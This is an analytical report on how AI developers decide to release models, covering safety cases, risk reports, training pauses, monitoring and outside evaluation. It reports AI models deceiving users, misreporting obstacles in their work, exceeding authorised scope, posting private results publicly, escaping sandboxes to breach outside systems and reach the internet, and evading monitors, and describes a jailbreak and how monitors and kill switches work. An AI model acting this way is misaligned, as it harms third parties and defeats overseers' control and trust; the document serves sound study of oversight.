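Under the version of Anthropic's policy in force in mid-2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of applying the policy, decided together whether to release a model. Before a release, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that elects some of its directors. The board and the trust could then object, but the policy didn't require their approval.

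Google DeepMind's 2025 framework required a corporate governance body to judge the safety case adequate before a general release, but didn't name the body. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute still couldn't tell who at the company could halt a deployment. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the people who approve a model are also responsible for its sales.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They often found it unclear who made the final decision or could veto it. Anthropic scored 75% for having a dedicated executive risk officer, but the median company scored zero, and seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. The scores cover only published frameworks, so a company with good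 unpublished procedures would also score badly.

Companies could fix this more easily than most problems in AI safety, because any company can write down who decides and who may object, whereas nobody knows how to measure uplift precisely. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 75% on governance if it matched the highest score among the twelve companies on each criterion. The median score was 20%, and this gap was wider than the gaps in the other three areas they assessed.

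### System cards, risk reports and safety cases

Companies justify their decisions in three main kinds of document:

| Document | What it covers | When the company writes it | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Test results and safeguards for one model or a small family | For a release | How much each result mattered to the decision |
| Risk report | The risks from all the company's models and practices together | Periodically | Anything after its cut-off date |
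| Safety case | An argument that one system is safe enough for a stated use | When someone has to justify that use | Dangers outside its stated scope |

A system card can contain a lot of evidence without explaining the release decision. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra covers subjects as different as mental-health conversations, hallucinations and whether the model follows restrictions. A reader can see that a score went down, but may not be able to tell whether a slightly lower score would have stopped the release.

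In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI (2026) separately commits to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might stop holding.

Those conditions could be more useful to outsiders than more scores. Suppose a company accepts a risk because attackers would need weeks of advice and it expects to ban them within days. If the company had published this reasoning, anyone who found a way to get the same advice in an afternoon would know that the company had to reconsider. OpenAI commits to publishing details of its risk assessments, but it doesn't specifically commit to publishing these conditions.

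### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers three dangers: misaligned models acting harmfully on their own, automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz, who reviewed the report, finds it odd that Anthropic left cyberattacks out of its main threat models. He understands the argument that cyberattacks alone aren't catastrophic enough, but thinks the company has to deal with them in practice.

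The report includes information that a system card probably wouldn't. In it, Anthropic says it doesn't intend to release its internal Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic also discloses mistakes, including a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of risk reports but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed so much information it could have withheld.

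Anthropic's argument about misalignment starts with the claim that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning they are bad at hiding their reasoning and actions. It then argues that widespread misalignment would probably have shown up by now, and that its defences would probably stop most of the remaining dangers. The individual claims imply a very low risk, but Anthropic rates it as low instead of very low because it might be wrong about some of them. It concedes that many of the other claims would fail if the models did have strong covert capabilities.

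The report covers events up to 15 July, about a month before publication. If capability doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated for cyber tasks, it grows about 16% in a month, which a reasonable safety margin could cover. The release of a new model is a bigger problem. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, so someone who relied on the August report that month would have had no assessment of the company's newest model. The section on misalignment covers only models that existed at the time of the report, so it has no forecasts to fill this gap.

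Some delay is unavoidable if a company wants to check a 186-page report. Anthropic could reduce the problem by publishing a short update whenever it releases a much stronger model or discovers a serious incident. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for an outside review of the report. It hadn't for this one, but Mowshowitz thinks it should next time.

### How a safety case works

A safety case has to connect its evidence to a conclusion, which makes mistakes in the reasoning easier to find. Suppose a developer wants to show that its model can't get a novice through the production step of the invented weapon attack. A small safety case could look like this:

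- *Claim*: the model cannot enable a novice to complete production.
- *Scope*: this version of the model, answering in text, for customers who can't fine-tune it, over the next six months.
- *Argument*: a novice can't complete production without help in working out why a step failed. The model can't give that help. Therefore it can't enable a novice to complete production.
- *Evidence*: novices solve 11% of a set of troubleshooting problems with the model and 10% without it.

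The logic is valid, so the claim is true if both premises are. But the evidence supports only the premise about the model. The other premise, that novices need help with troubleshooting, is an assumption about laboratory work that no test of the model can confirm.

Suppose that a novice who follows the model's written instructions has a 10% chance of success each time and can start again after a failure. Ten independent tries give about a 65% chance of at least one success, and the novice never has to find out what went wrong. The test results are still correct, but they no longer support the claim, and testing the model on more troubleshooting problems wouldn't help.

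If the developer is 99% sure that the model can't troubleshoot but only 70% sure that novices need troubleshooting, the argument can't justify more than 70% confidence in the claim. The developer would do better to watch novices work than to run more tests of the model.

A safety case covers only the deployment it describes. If the developer later connects the model to laboratory equipment, it needs a new case, even if every claim in the old one is still true. If the model does have the dangerous capability, the developer has to argue instead that the safeguards would contain it or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm.

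### The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind published a much more detailed argument of this kind, claiming that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by *scheming*, or covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. The company argued that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled person and a basic awareness of its own situation. It then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't have both.

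Barrett and colleagues (2026) examined this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Their team of six each worked about one day a week for three months. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft at the end.

The reviewers first read the safety case separately and noted their concerns. Then they analysed it together using Assurance 2.0, a method for finding any credible doubt that could change a safety case's conclusion. They listed reasons to doubt each step of the argument, worked out for themselves how severe harm could occur, and built counterarguments. They also tried a formal method of weighing the evidence, which made them think harder about it but didn't produce directly useful results.

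Their most serious objection was to the premise that a model would need exceptional stealth. Google DeepMind supported this premise partly by claiming that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues gave two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

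In both cases, access to an important system and a failure of the usual checks were enough to cause the damage, without any stealth. CrowdStrike is the stronger example because Knight Capital's loss was below the $1 billion threshold in one of the reviewers' definitions of severe harm. Both were accidents, and a saboteur might have found it harder to get a harmful change approved. But a model could presumably disguise sabotage as an ordinary mistake, which would take less skill than deceiving its overseers for months.

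The reviewers had to write their own definition of severe harm because the safety case didn't contain one. Elsewhere, Google DeepMind had defined it as significant harm to humanity and said that society should decide what qualifies. It is reasonable to leave that decision to society, but until the term is defined, nobody can check whether a model is unable to cause severe harm.

The case also didn't specify whether "the AI model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant use by Google DeepMind or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Search. A model that a few researchers use in a closed environment has far fewer opportunities to cause harm than one that edits code for billions of phones.

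It was also unclear how long the conclusion would hold. The case relies on the models lacking certain abilities, but Google DeepMind has commercial reasons to give them some of those abilities, because a model that understands its situation is more useful. Barrett and colleagues wanted the case to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

The review shows that the published argument didn't establish its conclusion, not that the conclusion was false or that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers also praised Google DeepMind for making its reasoning unusually explicit and releasing its tests, which made the review possible.

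Even after checking Google DeepMind's framework and the model card, the reviewers couldn't determine whether the company had used the case in its decision to release Gemini 2.5 or had written it only as research. If the company relied on the case, the weak premise was also a weakness in the decision. If it didn't, outsiders have a carefully argued document that doesn't explain the release.

Such reviews could fit into the time before a launch, though companies may object that they have no time for them. Six people working one day a week for three months put in roughly 78 days of work. Full time, the same team could have finished in about 13 working days, less than the three weeks that SecureBio had with GPT-6.2 Astra.

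### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The reason was the model's conduct, and the company didn't cite a new capability threshold. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and in some tests gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised, without checking with them.

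Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and reporting its work to users. The press accounts of her explanation don't specify the tests, the scores or the bar.

OpenAI had published part of the standard. Its Preparedness Framework gives examples of how the company might show that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm. One is evidence from large-scale use or realistic tests that the model consistently follows users' instructions. Lying to a user to appease them would count against this. The GPT-6 Astra system card, published less than a month before the decision, also had sections on obeying restrictions and avoiding deception. Outsiders could therefore have known that OpenAI cared about these behaviours, but the framework gives no pass mark for them.

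A pass mark would be hard to set, because OpenAI also wants its models to finish difficult work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at avoiding "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. A model isn't much use as an agent if it asks permission at every obstacle, but if it never asks, it may use an outside service when that is unsafe. Even a low failure rate can matter at scale. If an agent exceeded its authority in one task in 1,000, a service handling a million tasks a day would have 1,000 such cases, and their importance would depend on what the agent had done.

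OpenAI's later releases make it harder to infer what standard a model had to meet. In October, it released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that also met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI said Terra was more likely than its own predecessor to stay within scope and be honest about obstacles. OpenAI was thus willing to release a model with a Critical rating if it had suitable safeguards, but not one that misbehaved in ways for which it had published no limit.

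OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "Blocker Deception". According to the company's summary, quoted by Mowshowitz, the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. They performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) adds that the models resisted jailbreaks less well in early tests. OpenAI adjusted which requests the models refuse and said it was still investigating the omissions.

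So a decline in honest reporting helped stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra but not that of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI may have had a good reason. The decline could have been smaller in the newer model, or the company might have been willing to accept it in a model that stayed within scope. But OpenAI could also have become more tolerant because it wanted a new flagship. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money. Without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

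Shelving the model still counts in OpenAI's favour. The company gave up a planned launch in a very competitive market over behaviour apparently only somewhat worse than its predecessor's. A published limit would have let it show it was applying the same standard in November.

### Benefits, and risks that already exist

Even perfect tests couldn't determine whether a release is worth its risks. Ziosi and colleagues treat the deployment decision as a separate step with its own open problems, which follows the analysis of how likely and severe the harm is. They also point out that risk management standards define risk differently. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, counts opportunities as well as harms, while ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety, considers only the probability and severity of harm. Ziosi and colleagues give priority to the safety definition, which seems right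 for AI companies because including benefits in the risk estimate can make a dangerous model look safe.

Companies must consider a model's benefits at some point, or they would have no reason to release it. OpenAI's framework doesn't list benefits among the factors its Safety Advisory Group considers when judging whether safeguards are sufficient. Leadership makes the final decision, and the framework doesn't specify how leadership should weigh benefits against the remaining risk. Anthropic's August risk report has a section on the benefits of the company operating as a frontier AI developer, a subject in which it has a stake.

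It also matters which alternatives the company considers. Suppose the invented model would help medical researchers save lives, and that the company could offer it either to everyone or only to biologists it has vetted:

| Option | Lives saved a year | Added expected deaths a year | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vetted biologists only | 45 | 1 | 44 |
| Everyone | 50 | 8 | 42 |

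Releasing the model to everyone stays within the limit of 10 added deaths and saves far more lives than that, so a company that compared it only with no release would choose it. But compared with releasing the model only to biologists, releasing it to everyone saves five more lives and causes seven more deaths, so the restricted release is better. The calculation also treats all lives as interchangeable, although the people a weapon would kill haven't agreed to bear the risk for the patients who benefit.

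In cybersecurity, the same ability can help both defenders and attackers. Infobae reports that when Irregular tested GPT-6.2 Astra, the model found previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, including one that let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system. Those responsible for the systems can now fix the flaws, but an attacker could have used the same ability to exploit them. OpenAI tightened its default restrictions and acknowledged that this limits some legitimate research and makes the model less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. An evaluation could measure how much help defenders lose, but someone still has to decide how much of that loss to accept to prevent an attack.

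Companies can also argue that a release adds little to existing dangers. OpenAI's framework lets it lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are better than silently copying a careless competitor, but they still allow safeguards to weaken gradually. If every company promised only to be safer than the least careful one, they could all end up only slightly safer than it.

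OpenAI can take other companies' models into account without using this clause. The Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other deployments whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI must announce a change only when it lowers the level of safeguards it requires.

A deeper problem with the argument from marginal risk is that it can leave the same harm out of every developer's assessment. Suppose a rival's model already makes attackers 1.4 times as likely to succeed, which adds 8 expected deaths a year in the invented example. A second model that gives attackers the same help adds almost nothing, because they need only one, so its developer can truthfully report a marginal risk near zero. Once both models are available, the rival can report the same, since attackers would just switch if it withdrew its own. Neither company then counts the 8 expected deaths,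 although the risk remains.

Anthropic's risk report avoids this by estimating both the absolute risk from its models and the marginal risk given other developers' models. In the example, each company would have to report an absolute risk of 8 deaths alongside its marginal risk of zero. Readers could then see that the two companies would have to act together to reduce the absolute risk.

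## Applying the standard before and after release

A model can cause harm months before launch, while the company is training it, testing it or using it to write code, so a single safety check at launch comes too late to prevent that harm. It also misses evidence that appears only after release, when customers find new uses for the model and connect it to new tools. Launch is still a convenient time for a check, because the company has a finished model, a deadline and an executive who must approve the release.

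OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, whether or not the company plans to release it, but most of the requirements for a High model apply only at deployment. OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6 Sol as High rather than Critical in cybersecurity when a version of it was involved in the best-known AI incident of 2026.

### Harm from a test

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could carry out cyberattacks, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. Both models were running without their guardrails. They escaped from their isolated environment and broke into a database belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI tools and content, including the answers to the test. The harm came from an evaluation rather than a product. Steven Adler,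 a former OpenAI researcher, compared this to an aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers.

The problem extended beyond OpenAI to Anthropic, which disclosed on 30 July that Claude had breached three companies during testing. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* also notes this disclosure.

Removing the guardrails makes a capability test more accurate, but it also removes one of the protections a company relies on after release. OpenAI was counting on the isolated environment, or sandbox, to contain the models. A company needs a stronger sandbox as it gets better at eliciting dangerous capabilities.

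OpenAI disclosed another failure that month, in a model it had trained to work on long, open-ended tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that limited use by the company's own staff revealed failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed. In one case, the model ignored an instruction to keep its results private and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions before restoring limited access. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the persistence that helped the model solve a difficult mathematical problem also gave it more opportunities to misbehave.

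OpenAI sees this as an argument for releasing models in small steps and learning from each one. That is reasonable as long as the early failures are minor, but the company can't choose which failure comes first. Other developers also learned little from the GitHub posting at first, because OpenAI disclosed it at least ten weeks after it happened, according to Transformer's calculation.

Release tests might never reveal some harms from internal use. Staff with access to an unrestricted model could misuse it, and others could steal it. A model that helps with research could also falsify a few results or hide inconvenient ones, and so affect how the company trains its next model. Testing the next model before launch might not reveal the interference. This matters more as companies give models more of their work, and Anthropic says Claude already writes over 80% of the company's code.

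### The training pauses of 2026

As part of its response to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped using its frontier models in research systems for work that could run code or reach the internet, then let individual projects resume after checking them. When it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra on 7 August, it also paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gives these two developments as the background to the company's new precautions.

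The precautions included a pause in *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing well. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused this training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

A new incident led to a broader pause in September. OpenAI was training an agent to search a stored copy of the web, with no access to the live internet. On 20 September, the agent found a gap in the network restrictions and used it to send questions to a public chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

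| Pause | Reason | What had to happen before work resumed | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August: reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment | Hugging Face breach and evidence about Astra | OpenAI strengthened and attacked its research environments, and expanded monitoring | After two weeks |
| OpenAI, August: largest planned reinforcement learning run | Same | Smaller runs had to provide more evidence about behaviour, safeguards and alignment | 28 August |
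| OpenAI, September: all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Agent reached the internet during training | OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap, and do more red-teaming | 1 October |
| Anthropic, late 2026: pretraining of new frontier models | Unrelated to any incident, according to Anthropic | Six weeks had to pass | Depends on the start date |

OpenAI's three pauses have ended. OpenAI gave the restart date for the largest run when it announced Astra in September, and *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports the October restart. The last pause lasted 11 days, counting from the incident. OpenAI never resumed training the model that had reached the internet.

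Anthropic's six-week delay may not have ended. InfoCom's report on OpenAI's superintelligence proposals (2026), published on 1 December, mentions the delay but gives no start date. If the delay had just begun when the report was published, it would last until mid-January 2027.

The two companies' approaches have different weaknesses. A fixed delay ends on schedule even if nothing has become safer, though an impatient company can less easily shorten it by judging its own safeguards favourably. OpenAI's September conditions were tied to safety, but only one required a specific result: the company had to establish that the gap was closed. Any amount of extra red-teaming would have satisfied the other condition.

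The red-teaming turned out to be essential, because closing only the gap from September would have left many other ways out of OpenAI's research environments. OpenAI set AI agents to attack those environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every service that still had limited internet access.

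OpenAI decided to train its frontier models without any internet access until it has adequate safeguards. It also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That finding doesn't rule out routes that take more effort, which a more capable model might find.

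### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI's account of the September incident illustrates why it helps to write down a safety argument before training. The company's safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, but the second held. OpenAI could therefore see which part of its argument had failed, and that its other training runs might depend on the same assumption.

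On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI went further with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A model changes throughout such a run, so a document written at the start could describe a much less capable system than the one the developer is training a month later.

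The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* groups the proposed guidelines under alignment training, containment and monitoring:

- To improve alignment, developers should remove tasks that accidentally reward cheating, penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, and track how often models recognise that they are being tested.
- To improve containment, they should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes using saved versions of the model they are training, after analysing whether it is safe to do so.
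- To improve monitoring, they should set up alerts that reach a person on call and pause the run automatically, and store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter.

OpenAI also recommends hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders used in training. Otherwise, training could reward the model for reasoning that looks innocent, and monitors would lose one of their best sources of information.

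The September incident is a reason not to rely on alignment training alone. OpenAI said its reward system already correctly penalised this behaviour, but the agent did it anyway. Containment also failed, so detection depended on the monitors.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning. They don't apply when the company gives the trained model to its staff, even though the model may then have access to much more than it did during training.

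### OpenAI's three stages

In November 2026, OpenAI described how its protections work together across research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review between stages. It relies on four layers: alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. The importance of each layer varies by stage.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
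| Research | A training environment with no live internet | Sandboxes with limited permissions, virtual machines, and network and cloud boundaries |
| Internal deployment | More of the internet, staff messages, code and company systems | Alignment, system-level protections and real-time monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers, and the tools they connect | Protection against misuse and misalignment at scale |

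The details of the first two stages come from ITHome's summary of OpenAI's November post (2026). They suggest that the most important review is the one between research and internal deployment. A model that can't reach anything outside its sandbox is fairly safe even if it is badly aligned, but it isn't much use to a programmer. When the company lets the model out, it has to rely more on the model's alignment. The evidence for that alignment comes largely from tests that may have missed something, as they did with the long-running model.

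OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes another limitation of these tests. In one study, models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so such tests can help a company choose the better-behaved of two models. But they may not reliably show how often either will misbehave.

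Monitoring has to catch problems that tests miss. In August, OpenAI began using classifiers that examine a model's internal activity as it produces each token. Automated investigators then review anything suspicious. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. According to Help Net Security, the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activity.

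To test this system, OpenAI replayed its records of the Hugging Face incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in the replay, the monitors sent an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, which would have left plenty of time to stop them. But OpenAI built the system after studying this incident, so the replay is weak evidence of how well the system would detect a different kind of attack.

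The September incident was a better test because nobody had planned it. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run didn't stop automatically, staff were confused about whether it should have, and nobody stopped it until about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the August rule applied to this run, staff missed its deadline by about two hours.

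OpenAI has since built a central control that can stop a model from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. It works from the system that runs the models, so researchers don't have to build a shutdown mechanism into each project. This fixes the technical part of the delay, but someone still has to give the order. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, also found a way agents could have hidden hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations haven't verified this.

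### When to test a released model again

OpenAI has promised to reassess its safeguards if new evidence appears, which can happen long after a release. But unless a company specifies which events count as new evidence, it can keep postponing the reassessment.

New tools are an obvious trigger for reassessment. In the invented example about weapons, the unprotected model made attackers five times as likely to succeed, and safeguards that let 10% of them through kept the average uplift at 1.4 times, just under the limit of 1.5. Suppose a new tool for planning experiments raises the unprotected uplift to nine times. The average uplift rises to 1 + 8 × 10% = 1.8 times, which is over the limit, even though the safeguards work as well as before. To meet the limit, the developer would have to let through no more than 6.25% of attackers.

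Better elicitation can have the same effect. If someone publishes a prompting method that doubles a model's success rate on difficult tasks, the developer should repeat the tests on which the model scored just below a threshold. It doesn't need to repeat every test, since where the model scored far below the threshold, it may still do so.

A longer running time can reveal behaviour that short tests miss. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of doing something unauthorised in each hour of work. A company that tests it in 300 one-hour sessions has about a 74% chance of seeing nothing wrong. An agent that runs for a week has about a 15% chance of doing something unauthorised. These figures assume the risk is the same in every hour, but a persistent agent might become more likely to break a rule after its permitted methods have failed, as the agent did in September.

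Evidence of misuse should also prompt new tests, since it may show that attackers can do something the company thought they couldn't. An incident at another developer should also prompt new tests if both companies rely on similar protections. In either case, the company should check its other models too.

But a list of events misses gradual changes that nobody reports, so a regular review is also useful. According to Blockport, OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports for its most capable models. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. The six-month review is a reasonable backstop, but it is far too slow for a jailbreak discovered three days after launch.

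### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic had to deal with such a discovery in June 2026. It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small number of trusted cybersecurity partners. On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on both. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order required the company to cut off foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

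The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. With their method, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic and the government then spent two weeks reviewing the evidence with Amazon and others.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to major new models, faster warnings about serious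 jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026) calls the result "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

The suspension may not have prevented much harm. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, attackers lost nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. These are Anthropic's own findings, and the company had a strong interest in getting its model back on the market. But they concern specific tasks and named models, so the government could check them.

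The government's initial caution is easier to defend. A new model had been public for three days, one of its safeguards had failed, and officials may not have known whether the failure was minor or would expose the full capabilities of Mythos 5. Waiting would have been risky if the jailbreak had been serious. But without a common rating for jailbreaks, officials had no agreed way to match their response to how serious the failure was. Restrictions based on nationality were also a poor fit for the problem, since Americans can misuse a jailbreak as easily as anyone else.

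A standard prepared in advance could have specified a quicker and narrower response. For example, the developer might have to send all cybersecurity requests to a weaker model while officials compared the jailbroken model with others already on the market. Defenders would lose some help for a few days, but people who used the model for unrelated work would keep their access. If the comparison showed that the jailbroken model offered attackers something new, the developer would suspend it until the safeguards passed a stated test. Even the permanent fix, Anthropic's new classifier, blocks more harmless requests during routine programming.

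### A threshold without a launch date

Deciding when a standard should apply is much harder for internal use than for release. A released model has a version number and a launch date, but no one has to announce when internal deployment begins. One researcher may try an unfinished model on Monday, and by Friday a hundred agents inside the company may be running a newer version.

Existing rules are vague about when a standard starts to apply. OpenAI applies its Frontier Governance Framework to released models, but to internal ones only "in some cases", where the risk comes from models getting around oversight. California's SB 53 requires large developers to review their safeguards before they deploy a frontier model or use it "extensively internally", but doesn't specify how much use is extensive. A company could set a threshold, such as 50 employees or 1,000 hours of agent work, but a single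 agent with access to a sensitive system could do more damage than a thousand agents without that access.

The check could also be tied to a measurement taken during training. OpenAI has proposed that developers prove they have adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass an agreed level of capability, measured partly by *perplexity*, or how well a model predicts text. A company could measure this before launch and without having the model attack anything. But according to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at hacking with little change in its perplexity.

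It seems more practical to require a check before a model gets any important new permission, such as access to the live internet, the ability to change the company's main code, or the right to act without a person's approval. A company can log when it grants these permissions, and they are closely related to how much harm the model could do. This rule wouldn't cover a model that obtained access nobody had granted, so the company would need monitoring for that. It would also have to review combinations of permissions, since several that look harmless separately could be dangerous together.

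Even then, the test itself may be the first dangerous event, as it was in July. A company needs a strong enough sandbox to run a hacking test safely, so it has to choose the initial protections from a forecast of the model's capabilities. OpenAI does something like this when it applies its monitoring rules to every model "of Sol capability or higher", but someone has to decide whether an unfinished model belongs in that group. The safest default is to assume that each new frontier model is at least as capable as the last one until tests show otherwise, and to add a margin for any further capabilities it may have gained.

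## How outside evaluators check the developer's conclusions

In most of the cases so far, the developer set the threshold, ran most of the tests, judged the results and decided on the release. The developer could be wrong at any of these steps, and readers of a system card often couldn't tell. Outside evaluators can test the model themselves, check whether the developer's argument supports its conclusion, or go inside the company to see what its staff and systems do.

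| Job | Access it needs | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | The version the company means to release, preferably one that doesn't refuse, with enough time and computing power | Dangerous abilities or behaviour that the developer missed or underrated | Whether the company acts on the result |
| Reviewing the argument | The unredacted report, the data behind it, and staff who answer questions | Missing steps, weak evidence and misreported results | Facts the company left out |
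| Examining practices | Internal models, records, code, monitoring systems and staff | Differences between what the company promises and what it does | Anything the team has no time or permission to examine |

Good results in one job are little evidence of good results in the others. For example, a model could pass every outside test even if the company developing it ignores its own monitoring alerts.

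### Government tests before release

AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models for developers. In 2025, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had given both of them early versions of its o3 model as well as the release candidates. Private testers, including METR and Apollo Research, also took part. Early versions let testers prepare their tools before the final model arrives, which helps when they have only weeks to work.

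In 2026, AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software or suppliers the target trusts. Nobody had requested the attack, and its targets were outside the assigned task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

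The result doesn't seem to have delayed Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September, before AISI reported the finding on 28 September. The released product had the classifiers that were off in the test, so the figure doesn't show how often customers' agents would behave this way. But such classifiers mainly guard against malicious users. If a user makes a legitimate request and the agent attacks somebody else, the company depends more on the monitors that watch the agent's actions. A test with those monitors switched on would have been more informative about the product.

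OpenAI wants outside testers to specify which claim their set-up was meant to test. This would help because testing whether a model can do something requires a different set-up from testing whether the product will do it.

The US institute's work on Claude Fable 5 is a clearer case of testing that affected access to a model. The institute tested Anthropic's old and new safeguards before the government lifted its export controls. But the government could keep the model off the market because it had imposed those controls, and a tester without such backing can only report its findings.

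### METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic

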